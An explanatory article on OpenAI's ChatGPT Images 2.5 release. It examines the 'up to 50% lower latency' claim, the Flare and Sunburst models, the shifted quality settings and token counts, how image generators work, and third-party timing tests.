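# Faster generation and reference photos in ChatGPT Images 2.5

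## What is ChatGPT Images 2.5, and what did it change?

ChatGPT Images is the part of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that makes and edits pictures. Users describe the image they want, or upload a picture and describe the changes. OpenAI released version 2.5 on September 8, 2026, as the successor to Images 2.0, which came out that April. Images 2.6 followed on November 4. In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI said that ChatGPT Images and the company's image models for developers were together producing more than 3 billion images a week.

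OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Images 2.5 cuts the wait for an image by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0, and keeps the subject of a user's photo more recognisable in the new picture. Of OpenAI's claims for the release, these two matter most to anyone who wants a picture of a real person, pet or object.

The rollout began on launch day and covered every tier of ChatGPT on desktop, mobile and web. It also included ChatGPT Work, a separate mode of ChatGPT, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to OpenAI's help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers get "Images with thinking", in which the model reasons about a request before it draws, with Enterprise and Edu to follow. OpenAI also warns all users there that complex requests may take a few minutes.

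### The claims about speed and reference photos

OpenAI said it had reduced image generation latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the finished image, by up to 50%. At that maximum, a picture that took a minute with Images 2.0 would take thirty seconds, but the average reduction may be smaller.

A reference photo is a picture that the user supplies so that its subject, style or setting appears in the new image. For example, a user might upload a photo of a dog and ask to see it as an astronaut. Likeness is how recognisable the dog is in the result. Fidelity is how closely the result keeps everything that should carry over from the input, including likeness, layout and text. If the astronaut is plainly the same dog but the name on its collar has turned to gibberish, the image has good likeness but poor fidelity.

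OpenAI said that Images 2.5 was faster and better at moving a familiar subject into a new setting, style or composition. It said subjects looked more recognisable and were more likely to keep their distinctive features. It gave a figure only for the speed gain. Its evidence for likeness was sample pictures and praise from early customers, which don't show how often a face or a pet comes out right.

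In *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), published on launch day, Axios found in early testing that the new version was faster than the old one and much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets, which image generators had struggled with in the past. This supports OpenAI's claim, but it is one newsroom's impression of its own pictures.

OpenAI also promised that Images 2.5 would be better at changing only what the user asked for and at keeping earlier changes in place through a long conversation. This was meant to reduce drift, the unrequested changes that build up over successive edits. Drift matters for likeness because a jaw or a pair of eyes can shift slightly with each edit, and after several edits the picture may no longer look like the same person.

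The release's other features were Sketch, for drawing a rough guide inside ChatGPT; templates for formats such as posters; comments that users place directly on an image; and an option to share the prompt with the picture.

### Flare and Sunburst

Images 2.5 is available as two models in OpenAI's API, the interface that lets developers' programs send requests to its models and receive results. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is smaller and faster. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst takes longer and is meant for precise work, such as finished advertising images or product pictures that must hold up through several rounds of editing. The previous version was called Images 2.0 in ChatGPT and had only one name in the API, GPT-Image-2.

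OpenAI's speed claim for developers applies to Flare, the model it recommended for most applications. The launch post says Flare makes higher-quality images than GPT-Image-2 at 50% lower latency. But OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* describes Flare's quality as "comparable" to GPT-Image-2's and says only Sunburst exceeds it. The guide's more modest claim is safer for developers to plan around, since OpenAI wrote the guide for people deciding whether to switch. Both documents say the two models preserve subjects in reference photos better than GPT-Image-2 did.

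A developer can also choose a quality setting, which controls how much detail the model renders. The options are low, medium, high, xhigh, max and auto. Version 2.5 added xhigh and max, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

OpenAI charges developers for images by the output token, the unit it uses to measure generated images. The API response that delivers an image also includes its token count, according to OpenAI's API reference. The model page, *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, lists a price of $30 per million output tokens, so an image of 1,000 tokens would cost three cents. OpenAI also charges for reference photos as input, at $8 per million tokens.

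These rates match GPT-Image-2's, but the price per picture can still differ because the number of tokens can. In the thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported in mid-September, after working through OpenAI's price calculator, that the cheapest and most expensive settings used as many tokens as they had on GPT-Image-2, but that the new models divided that range into five steps instead of three. If so, "max" on version 2.5 corresponds to "high" on GPT-Image-2. Running both models at "high" then compares a middle setting on the newer model with the top setting on the older one, which would make the newer model look faster and could make its images look less detailed.

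### Which model does a ChatGPT user get?

OpenAI has not made clear whether ChatGPT uses Flare, Sunburst or both. It introduced them in the launch post as models for developers, and its help page for ChatGPT users mentions neither. The safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, covers both models under the one product name, which suggests that both may serve the app but doesn't confirm it. The report names only Sunburst when describing OpenAI's layers of safety filters.

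Press coverage does not settle the matter either. SiliconANGLE reported that Flare is the default when someone first opens the app. But OpenAI, in a passage about the API, calls Flare the default choice for most applications, meaning the programs that developers build. The reporter may have had better information, or may have taken "applications" to mean the ChatGPT app.

The technology site The Decoder described the update in a headline as "not the same for everyone". A summary of that report, gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), says the difficulty is that OpenAI had not fully specified which model each user gets, on which subscription, or when.

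Users on the developer forum were just as unsure. One Pro subscriber asked Codex to use version 2.5, and Codex reported that the files it had made were labeled "gpt-image", version 2.0. The old model may still have been in use during the rollout, or OpenAI may not have updated the label. Another user described automatic routing, with Flare handling everyday requests and Sunburst handling precise text, intricate layouts or heavy editing. The design is plausible, but the user prefaced the description with "AFAIK" and gave no source, and OpenAI's launch post, help page and system card don't confirm it.

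The same user wrote that only the API allows an explicit choice between the two. That seems slightly too strict, because elsewhere in the thread someone used a command-line program to request Sunburst by name through a ChatGPT subscription, and posted the result beside one from Flare. But OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a way to choose in the ordinary app.

This uncertainty limits what a test in the app can show. Someone who times an image or judges a portrait there is testing whichever model OpenAI served that day, without knowing which one it was. However, a developer can choose the model by naming Flare or Sunburst in an API request.

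### The releases before and after

OpenAI's current line of image models began in 2025. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, a new image generator in ChatGPT went viral early that year, and OpenAI released the same technology to developers in April as gpt-image-1. Four releases have followed.

| Release in ChatGPT | Name in the API | Launch | API status, early December 2026 |
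|---|---|---|---|
| New Images model | GPT Image 1.5 | December 16, 2025 | Shutdown date was December 1, 2026 |
| Images 2.0 | GPT-Image-2 | April 21, 2026 | Shutdown due February 10, 2027 |
| Images 2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Sunburst | September 8, 2026 | No retirement announced |
| Images 2.6 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst | November 4, 2026 | No retirement announced |

When OpenAI launched GPT Image 1.5, it already advertised generation up to four times faster and edits that kept people's appearance consistent. The September claims for version 2.5 therefore describe further progress on speed and faithfulness to the original, which OpenAI had been working on for at least nine months. The two claims of faster generation use different baselines.

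OpenAI called ChatGPT Images 2.5 an improvement on its predecessor, Images 2.0, which had topped the field in April. OpenAI announced Images 2.0 in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), and within twelve hours the model led every category of Image Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between pairs of images. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gives its score as 1,512, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 and the largest lead the leaderboard had recorded. Under the standard formula for Elo scores, which such leaderboards use, a gap of that size means that voters would prefer the leader in about four comparisons out of five.

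Version 2.5 was the newest release for only eight weeks. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced images "50% faster than before", animated GIFs and new versions of both Flare and Sunburst. By then OpenAI counted 4 billion images a week. It released the new version in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and its help page describes no way for ChatGPT users to go back to an older one.

Developers can still call the 2.5 models. Neither Flare 2.5 nor Sunburst 2.5 is on OpenAI's public list of models due for retirement, which is recent enough to include a November 10 notice for GPT-Image-2. The developer guide *Image generation* covers version 2.6 but still explains how to request the 2.5 models by name. On the day their successors came out, OpenAI also added a feature to the 2.5 models that lets users guide edits by drawing marks on the image.

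Still, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* lists Flare 2.5 among the existing setups for which the company suggests testing a newer model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least three months' notice before retiring an image model, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Notice given after November 10 would therefore normally keep the 2.5 models running past February 10, 2027.

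## What does "up to 50% lower latency" promise?

On launch day, OpenAI claimed "up to 50%" lower latency for Images 2.5 as a whole and "50% lower latency", without the "up to", for Flare. It gave no figure for Sunburst and mentioned only "longer generation times". OpenAI presumably meant longer than Flare's, and it did not say whether Sunburst is faster or slower than GPT-Image-2.

"Up to 50%" describes the best case. Suppose ten pictures each took 40 seconds with Images 2.0. If one now takes 20 seconds and the other nine take 36, the claim would be true, but the average wait would have fallen by only 14%. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, similarly noted that a maximum reduction doesn't establish how much faster every image or series of edits will be.

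The flat 50% figure for Flare is a stronger promise than "up to 50%", but OpenAI didn't say whether it was an average or the result of one typical request. Among companies that resell the model, CometAPI repeats the flat 50%, while APIYI writes "up to 50%" and attributes that to OpenAI. "Up to 50%" is better to plan around, because OpenAI warns developers in its prompting guide that a speed gain on one workload doesn't establish a fixed gain on another.

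### "Lower latency" and "faster"

Some press coverage changed the wording. Axios reported that the new model could generate images "up to 50 percent faster", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) uses almost the same phrase.

Taken strictly, "50% faster" is a smaller promise than OpenAI's "up to 50% lower latency." Latency is the time an image takes, while speed is the number of images a model makes in a given time. Cutting a 40-second wait by 50% leaves 20 seconds, which doubles the speed. Raising the speed by 50% cuts the same wait by only a third, to about 27 seconds. In general, cutting latency by a fraction *r* multiplies speed by 1/(1 − *r*).

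Most people who read "50% faster" probably expect half the wait, so the looser wording does little harm to someone making a single image. It matters more to a developer estimating capacity. A program that makes images one after another, at 40 seconds each, produces 90 an hour. Halving the latency raises that to 180, whereas a 50% gain in speed raises it to 135.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI didn't publish a baseline generation time with the claim, so readers can't convert the percentage into seconds. A 50% cut would save five seconds on a ten-second wait and 90 seconds on a three-minute wait. OpenAI also didn't specify the prompts, image size, quality setting or server load, or say whether the flat 50% figure was a mean or a best case.

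The missing quality setting could change the claim's meaning most, because tests by three companies support the forum user's reading of the new quality scale. The day after the launch, APIYI counted the output tokens in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The 2.5 models used 1,756 tokens at "high" and 7,024 at "max", and GPT-Image-2 also used 7,024 at "high". Tosea, which sells a tool for making slides, concluded that the quality scale had moved by two steps. *GPT Image 2.5 API* (2026), a post by Segmind, which sells access to image models, reports that the newer models used about a quarter of the tokens at every matching setting above "low".

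A comparison with both generations at "high" would therefore have overstated Flare's gain in speed. If OpenAI timed Flare at "max" against GPT-Image-2 at "high", both models produced the same number of tokens, and the halving would be a real gain. A comparison at "low" would also be roughly fair, since Segmind counted 200 tokens for both generations at that setting. Segmind's timings with both models at "high" showed latency falling by well over half, which suggests that OpenAI's 50% came from some other comparison. But Segmind ran the two generations on different days with different prompts.

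Image size allows almost as much variation. OpenAI lists size among the things that affect response time, and it lets developers request anything from about 0.66 million to 8.3 million pixels, a more than twelvefold range.

In ChatGPT it's also unclear when to stop timing. One user in the developer forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* reported that when the chatbot was set to reason about a request, it sometimes showed a complete image labeled "preview", then replaced it with a retouched version. Timing to the preview gives a shorter wait than timing to the final image. The user didn't see this happen in "instant" mode.

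OpenAI does not appear to have filled these gaps since. It calls Flare "our fastest model for high-quality, everyday image generation" on the model's page but gives no time in seconds. The prompting guide for version 2.5 advises developers to measure response times on their own work, including slow responses, failures and retries, and the guide to version 2.6 repeats much of this advice. The advice is good, but developers can't use it to check the original claim, because nobody outside the company can repeat a test without knowing its conditions.

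A little more detail would have made the 50% claim more useful. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* claims that the company's Flash model generates images 2.8 times faster than GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. That is also a vendor's figure for its own product, but Microsoft specifies the rival model and the setting, so a developer knows what to run for comparison.

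### Is Flare better than GPT-Image-2, or about as good?

The launch post describes Flare's images as "higher-quality", while the prompting guide describes them only as "comparable". The difference matters because developers could already get faster images from GPT-Image-2 by choosing a lower quality setting, so a claim of lower latency means little unless quality is maintained.

If Flare's images are better than GPT-Image-2's, users get higher quality as well as a shorter wait, and the 50% figure covers only part of the improvement. If they are about as good, the shorter wait is the main benefit. If they are slightly worse for some kinds of picture, part of the time saved came from lowering quality, and a fair test for those pictures would compare Flare with GPT-Image-2 at a lower setting.

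OpenAI's advice on switching fits "comparable" better. In the guide, OpenAI suggests Flare to developers who are satisfied with GPT-Image-2 and tells them to check whether they can cut the wait while keeping acceptable quality. It suggests Sunburst to developers whose complex work is beyond GPT-Image-2. If OpenAI were confident that Flare made clearly better images than GPT-Image-2, Flare would be worth trying first for the second group too, since it is faster than Sunburst.

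The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to. The guide treats image quality separately from precise editing and preserving the subject, and OpenAI says both models improved at the last two. "Higher-quality images" in the launch post may refer more loosely to all three.

Early public votes are consistent with either wording. CometAPI cites a September 9 snapshot of Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, in which Flare had an Elo score of 1,399 and GPT-Image-2 had 1,381. (Elo scores are relative, so these shouldn't be compared with GPT-Image-2's score of 1,512 in April.) With an 18-point gap, voters would prefer Flare's picture about 53% of the time. The margins of error were 13 points for Flare and 4 for GPT-Image-2, so the real gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Sunburst, at 1,421, would beat GPT-Image-2 about 56% of the time.

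These scores came one day after the release, and The Rundown AI described the new entries as preliminary. They also don't cover pictures made from reference photos. For images made from text, though, Flare can fairly be described as about as good, perhaps slightly better, and the speed claim is best read as half the wait for similar quality.

### OpenAI's other speed claims

OpenAI worded its speed claims for GPT Image 1.5 and Images 2.6 differently, so the same 40-second picture gives different results.

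| Release | OpenAI's wording | Compared with | A 40-second image would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5, December 2025 | "up to 4x faster" | The previous model | 10 seconds at best |
| Images 2.5, September 2026 | latency reduced "by up to 50%" | Images 2.0 | 20 seconds at best |
| Images 2.6, November 2026 | "50% faster than before" | Presumably Images 2.5 | 20 or about 27 seconds |

The December claim came with as little detail as the September one. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) gives no starting time or test conditions. OpenAI's social media announcement also left out the "up to" and promised "4x faster", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT images 4x faster and easier on the eyes*, which quotes both the announcement and the launch post.

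For Images 2.6, OpenAI left out "up to" and wrote "faster" instead of "lower latency". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI meant half the wait or 1.5 times the speed, or whether the figure covers Flare, Sunburst or both. OpenAI did say that Flare 2.6 can make an image in as little as six seconds at low quality.

The six-second figure isn't enough to calculate how long Flare 2.5 took, because "as little as" describes the quickest case and OpenAI didn't say that the 50% gain applies at low quality. If it does, Flare 2.5 would have taken 12 seconds at the same setting if Flare 2.6 halved the time, or nine seconds if Flare 2.6 ran at 1.5 times the speed.

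Version 2.6 also has a new setting, complexity, which controls how much the model plans before it renders. The default is "high", and OpenAI warns in its image generation guide that higher complexity can increase latency. Any comparison between 2.5 and 2.6 may therefore depend on that setting too.

If each of the last two releases had halved the wait, a 40-second image would have dropped to 20 seconds in September and 10 in November. Combined with the fourfold gain claimed in December, that would make OpenAI's image generation sixteen times as fast in under a year, cutting a 160-second wait to 10 seconds.

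That multiplication isn't safe, partly because the two releases may not give their largest gains on the same pictures. For example, one picture might go from 40 seconds to 20 in September and then to 18 in November, while another goes from 40 to 36 and then to 18. Each release halves the wait for one of the pictures, but both end up at 18 seconds rather than the 10 that multiplying the gains would give.

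The claims also can't be combined, because Images 2.0 came between the December and September models. If it was slower than GPT Image 1.5, some of September's improvement only made up for that slowdown.

Average waits on Segmind suggest that image generation has sped up less overall than OpenAI's claims imply. The platform lists 39.7 seconds for GPT Image 1, 37.3 for GPT Image 1.5, 54.1 for GPT-Image-2 and 13.6 for Flare 2.5. OpenAI advertised GPT Image 1.5 as up to four times faster, but its average wait was only 6% shorter than GPT Image 1's, and GPT-Image-2 took 45% longer than GPT Image 1.5. From GPT Image 1 to Flare, the average speed roughly tripled, while multiplying OpenAI's claimed gains of up to fourfold and twofold gives an increase of up to eightfold. These averages cover whatever sizes and settings customers chose, and Flare had been available for only hours, so they are no substitute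 for a controlled test.

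## Why does an image take so long, and how can the wait be cut?

An image takes a long time mostly because the model has to generate so many tokens. A short chatbot reply is perhaps two hundred tokens, while OpenAI's early GPT Image models produced 4,160 for one square image at high quality. Safety checks, reasoning and file handling add to the wait.

### The path of a request

OpenAI documents most of the steps between a prompt and a finished picture, but it gives no time for any of them.

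Before a request reaches the image model, OpenAI uses a language model to check it and refuses requests that appear to break its rules. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety classifiers" doing the same step. If those were smaller models, as classifiers often are, the newer check may take slightly longer.

In ChatGPT, a chat model also handles the request. With thinking turned on, it can reason about the picture and search the web before drawing starts. The Next Web reported that this mode also verifies its output, which may explain why a forum user saw ChatGPT replace previews. Each time a preview is replaced, the user has to wait for a second generation. OpenAI documents the reasoning and searching, but their timing relative to the policy check is inferred.

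Developers can leave out the chat model by using OpenAI's Image API, which sends a prompt straight to Flare or Sunburst. The Responses API instead uses a chat model that calls the image model as a tool.

If the user has supplied reference photos, a separate safety model checks them together with the prompt, because an innocent photo can come with a harmful instruction. The system must then encode each photo as numbers that the image model can use. OpenAI doesn't describe the encoder, but its billing implies one, since input images count as tokens, according to OpenAI's *Images and vision*. GPT-Image-2 processes every reference photo at high fidelity, which OpenAI warns can raise the number of input tokens. More input probably means a somewhat longer wait, though OpenAI doesn't give a figure.

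Then the model generates the picture, and the safety model checks it before the user sees it. A refusal at this last check wastes the most time, since the user has already waited for the whole generation. Developers can usually tell at which stage a request was blocked, because the error message labels it "input" or "output".

The last step is delivering the image, which the API sends as a PNG by default. OpenAI recommends JPEG to developers who care about latency because it is faster. OpenAI also marks each picture as AI-made with an invisible watermark and a record of its origin. It doesn't document when it adds these, but presumably it adds at least the record after generation.

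According to OpenAI, a developer can also request up to three partial images while the model is still working, and each adds 100 output tokens. The user sees something sooner, but the finished image doesn't arrive any faster.

Generation probably takes up most of the wait when the chat model isn't reasoning. For the models before GPT-Image-2, OpenAI told developers that latency was proportional to the number of tokens in the image. That could be roughly true only if the checks and delivery took little time compared with generation.

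Even short fixed steps make it harder to halve the total wait. Suppose a 40-second wait consists of 36 seconds of generation and 4 seconds of fixed steps. Halving the generation time cuts the total by 45%, to 22 seconds. To halve the total to 20 seconds, generation time would have to fall by 56%, to 16 seconds.

### Two ways of generating an image

Modern image generators usually work on compressed representations of images rather than directly on pixels. *Flow to the Mode* (Sargent, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best systems have generally had two stages. In the first, one part learns to compress images into a much smaller representation. In the second, the main model learns to generate that representation, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

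An autoregressive model generates the compressed image one piece, or token, at a time, much as a chatbot writes text. In most systems each token stands for a square patch of the picture, according to *Language-Guided Image Tokenization for Generation* (2025). A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 tokens.

The model generates each token based on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. The picture therefore needs 4,096 passes through the network in sequence, which takes 41 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Each pass involves fairly little arithmetic, but the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory every time, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

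A diffusion model starts from random noise that covers the whole picture. At each step the network estimates what part of the current picture is noise and removes some of it. Broad shapes usually appear in the early steps and fine detail in the later ones. *2.3 Image Generation Inference Mechanics*, part of a textbook by Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, puts the usual number of steps at 30 to 50.

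That is far fewer passes than an autoregressive model needs, but each one takes much more computation because the network processes every patch at once. Many diffusion models also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference to follow the prompt more closely. Large pictures are especially slow because a standard transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, compares every patch with every other patch. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons.

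In an autoregressive model, the wait is roughly the number of tokens times the time per token. In a diffusion model, it is roughly the number of steps times the time per step. Every technique for faster generation reduces at least one of these factors.

Most image generators use diffusion, according to Baseten's *6.5 Image Generation Models*, but some recent ones, such as HunyuanImage-3.0, are closer to language models. In one kind of hybrid, an autoregressive model lays out the picture in tokens and a small diffusion model adds the detail the tokens lack.

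### What has OpenAI disclosed about its design?

OpenAI was fairly open about the first model in the current line. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (March 2025) describes the new image generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It says the generator is autoregressive, unlike OpenAI's older DALL·E models, which used diffusion. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* similarly calls the developer version a "natively multimodal language model", meaning one that handles images as well as text.

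The token counts that OpenAI published for the models before GPT-Image-2 closely fit this description. Each count equals the number of rows of patches multiplied by one more than the number of patches in each row.

| Quality | Patch width | Square, 1024×1024 | Portrait, 1024×1536 | Landscape, 1536×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 pixels | 16 × 17 = 272 | 24 × 17 = 408 | 16 × 25 = 400 |
| Medium | 32 pixels | 32 × 33 = 1,056 | 48 × 33 = 1,584 | 32 × 49 = 1,568 |
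| High | 16 pixels | 64 × 65 = 4,160 | 96 × 65 = 6,240 | 64 × 97 = 6,208 |

The extra token in each row looks like an end-of-line marker, which is useful to a model that writes a picture row by row. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but all nine counts match it exactly. It would also explain the small difference between portrait and landscape pictures with the same number of pixels, because a portrait has more rows and so more markers. On this reading, a higher quality setting cut the picture into smaller patches, and the wait was longer because there were more tokens.

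The pattern doesn't hold for GPT-Image-2. At high quality, OpenAI lists a square picture at 21.1 cents and a portrait at 16.5 cents, which works out to about 7,000 and 5,500 output tokens. The portrait has 50% more pixels but uses about 22% fewer tokens. The token counts testers reported for square pictures from Images 2.5 don't fit the old grid either. OpenAI must have changed how it represents images, how it counts tokens for billing, or both.

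Generation time may also depend less on token count than it used to. In the same guide, OpenAI tells developers that square images are typically the fastest to generate with GPT-Image-2, even though a square image can use more tokens than a larger portrait one. That advice may be left over from the older models, for which it made sense.

By Images 2.0, OpenAI had stopped discussing the model's design. It called the model a "generalist model" and "GPT for images", and declined to tell The Next Web whether it used diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid. "GPT for images" suggests a language model's design, but it could just as well refer to the range of things the model can do.

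OpenAI published no design details for Images 2.5 in its launch post or system card. The system card's "Model Data and Training" section covers only where the training data came from and how OpenAI filtered it.

One of the safety tests offers a weak clue to the models' design. OpenAI tested whether the models could help with biological or cyber attacks by having them draw pictures that contained written reasoning and a final answer, then grading the answer. A model that can attempt this has some of a language model's abilities, but a hybrid or a diffusion model working from a language model's instructions could have them too.

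Previews can't settle the question, because both kinds of model can show unfinished pictures. An autoregressive model that works row by row would naturally show a finished top and an empty bottom, but *Spectral Image Tokenizer*, a 2025 conference paper, presents an autoregressive model that starts with a rough version of the whole picture and then adds finer detail, as a diffusion model appears to do.

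The complexity setting introduced in Images 2.6 implies that the image model has its own planning stage, separate from any reasoning by the chat model. OpenAI suggests lower complexity for focused edits and warns that higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes. Images 2.5 may have had a similar stage that developers couldn't control, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

### Ways to shorten generation

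The simplest way to cut the wait is to use a smaller model. A network with half as many weights needs roughly half the arithmetic and half the memory reading for each pass, so every token or step takes less time. But a smaller network can store less information from its training data, and it tends to do worse on small lettering, crowded scenes and unusual objects.

Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite shows how fast a lightweight model can be. Nicole Brichtova presented it at a 2026 conference session summarised by AI Engineer as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. She gave its latency as about three seconds and said its quality approached that of the larger models. The latency figure is rounded and comes from the product's presenter, and it doesn't show how much of the speed came from the model's size.

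Distillation can recover some of the quality that a smaller model loses. Developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a slower "teacher", which often works better than training the student on the original data alone. The student can be smaller than the teacher, or the same size but need fewer passes. For example, if a diffusion model makes two passes per step, developers can train a student to produce the combined result in one, halving the total. The student usually repeats the teacher's mistakes, and its pictures may vary less from one attempt to the next.

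Autoregressive models can also save time by producing several tokens per pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and continues from there. If the small model guesses *k* tokens at a time and the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per large pass is

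(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*).

With four guesses and a 70% acceptance rate, each pass yields about 2.8 tokens. At 30% it yields only 1.4, and the time spent on guessing could cancel much of the gain. Low acceptance rates are a particular problem for images, because many different tokens would work equally well for a patch of grass or sky, and the small model often picks a different one from the large model. In its strict form, speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the output. Developers can loosen the check to accept more guesses, but the picture may get worse.

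Parallel decoding drops the check and predicts a group of tokens in each pass, so a picture of 4,096 tokens in groups of 16 needs 256 passes. However, the model can't base its prediction of one token on the others in the same group. If a face's two eyes fall in one group, each may look plausible but they may not match.

The equivalent way to speed up a diffusion model is to take fewer steps. Going from 50 steps to 25 halves the generation time, and going to four cuts it to less than a twelfth. Better mathematical methods allow somewhat larger steps without retraining. Very low step counts usually require distillation, in which a student model learns to cover several of a teacher model's steps in one. Baseten describes the number of steps as a trade-off between speed and quality. With too few steps, fine textures such as hair and skin often degrade first.

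Both kinds of model benefit from using fewer tokens per image. *SoftVQ-VAE* (2025) introduced a way to compress 256-by-256 and 512-by-512-pixel images into as few as 32 or 64 tokens. A grid of 16-pixel patches would need 256 and 1,024. The method's tokens aren't tied to individual patches, so the model can use fewer for an empty wall than for a face.

With this compression, denoising models generated up to 18 times as many small pictures in the same time, and up to 55 times as many larger ones. Quality remained competitive, with scores of 1.78 and 2.21 on FID, a measure of how closely a large set of generated pictures resembles real ones (lower is better).

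Someone waiting for a single picture may see a smaller improvement, because a system can produce more pictures overall by working on many at once. FID is also a poor measure of likeness. A model can make thousands of realistic faces and still lose the small scar or crooked tooth that makes one person recognisable, and heavy compression puts such details at risk.

*Language-Guided Image Tokenization for Generation* reduces the loss by giving the compressor a caption along with the picture. Because the caption already describes the main content, such as a brown dog on a beach, more of the tokens are free for the details. The method improved both the compression and the accuracy of the reconstructed pictures.

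A model can also save time by not finishing every picture. With the coarse-to-fine method in *Spectral Image Tokenizer* (2025), the first few tokens produce a rough version of the whole image. A user could look at several rough versions and have the model complete only the best one. This could save a lot of time for someone who normally makes five pictures and keeps one, though it wouldn't speed up a single finished picture.

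### How might OpenAI have sped up Images 2.5?

In its prompting guide, OpenAI calls Flare "the small model" and Sunburst "the base model". A difference in size would help explain why Flare is faster than Sunburst, but it doesn't explain the gain over Images 2.0. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-Image-2, so Flare may be small only in comparison with Sunburst.

Flare may also be a distilled version of Sunburst. "Base model" would suit a model from which OpenAI derived another, but it could also mean the standard version. A smaller model normally costs less to run, but OpenAI charges the same per token for both, so the prices don't show whether Flare was distilled.

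The best-supported explanation for at least part of the speed gain is that Images 2.5 uses fewer tokens. Testers found that it uses far fewer than GPT-Image-2 at most settings with the same name. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* guessed that OpenAI wanted to use the new model because lower token use makes generation faster and needs less computing power, while the results are still passable.

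Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's image team thinks about speed in these terms. *Inside Image Generation's Renaissance Moment* (2026), an outsider's summary of an OpenAI podcast about Images 2.0, lists token efficiency as a constraint on the product, because better pictures are useful only if generation stays fast enough for everyday work. But the podcast came out months before version 2.5, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI changed in that version.

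Tosea's *How to Use GPT Image 2.5* reports shorter times even at equal token counts, so fewer tokens can't explain all of the speedup. The rest could come from a smaller network, fewer passes, newer chips or less crowded servers.

Careful timing could rule out some of these explanations. Speeding up only the checks or the delivery would save about the same number of seconds on every picture, whatever its size or quality setting, while speeding up generation would save the most time on large and detailed pictures. Timing alone couldn't distinguish a smaller network from one that produces several tokens per pass, since both would look like a faster model.

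## How much faster was it in tests?

In the most careful comparison from launch week, Flare took 47% less time than GPT-Image-2 and Sunburst took 26% less on pictures that used the same number of output tokens. Other testers found the new models five or seven times as fast, but they had set both the old and new models to "high", which uses about a quarter as many tokens on Images 2.5 as it did before.

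### Tosea's slides

Tosea, which makes a slide tool, ran that comparison within hours of the release. It made 41 images through OpenAI's API, and none of the requests failed. Its launch-day guide is partly advertising because its product relies on image models, but it switches between models, so it has little reason to favor OpenAI.

The main test was a five-slide presentation for a fictional electric-car charger operator. It had a cover, an agenda and three pages full of figures. Each request contained the slide's outline and one to three brand templates as reference images, and specified an image size of 2,048 by 1,152 pixels. Tosea gave each model one attempt per slide and timed it from sending the request to receiving the file. Every slide in the table below used 1,413 output tokens.

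| Model | Quality setting | Mean time | Fastest and slowest slide | Reduction in mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | medium | 37.3 s | 35.2 s, 39.2 s | |
| Sunburst | high | 27.7 s | 27.1 s, 28.9 s | 26% |
| Flare | high | 19.7 s | 17.7 s, 22.3 s | 47% |

The three ranges don't overlap, so the models' order by speed is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are less certain. Flare's slowest slide took 37% less time than GPT-Image-2's fastest, and Flare's fastest took 55% less than GPT-Image-2's slowest, so five slides are too few to distinguish a 47% cut from the 50% that OpenAI claimed for Flare.

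Sunburst's times fell within 1.8 seconds of each other, compared with 4.0 seconds for GPT-Image-2. Flare's spread of 4.6 seconds was slightly wider than GPT-Image-2's, although Tosea wrote that times varied less on the new models.

All three models cost about 5.9 cents a slide, so the shorter wait didn't cost extra. Generating 30 slides one after another would take nearly nine minutes less with Flare. If a program requested all 30 at once, the saving would be closer to 17 seconds, because the deck is ready when the slowest slide arrives.

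Tosea then had each model render one slide at 5,650 tokens. GPT-Image-2 took 82.9 seconds, Sunburst took 59.8 (28% less) and Flare took 33.7 (59% less). Flare's advantage may therefore grow with more detailed pictures, but the test used only one picture per model.

Tosea tested only business slides, not portraits or pictures made from personal photos, and describes its averages as indicative. It ran all its tests on launch day, when the load on OpenAI's servers may have been unusual for either version.

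### Why "high" against "high" misleads

Tosea matched the models by token count because of the shift in the quality settings. For the same 2,048-by-1,152 slide, it counted these output tokens:

| Quality setting | GPT-Image-2 | Flare and Sunburst 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 157 | 157 |
| medium | 1,413 | 367 |
| high | 5,650 | 1,413 |
| xhigh | Not available | 2,511 |
| max | Not available | 5,650 |

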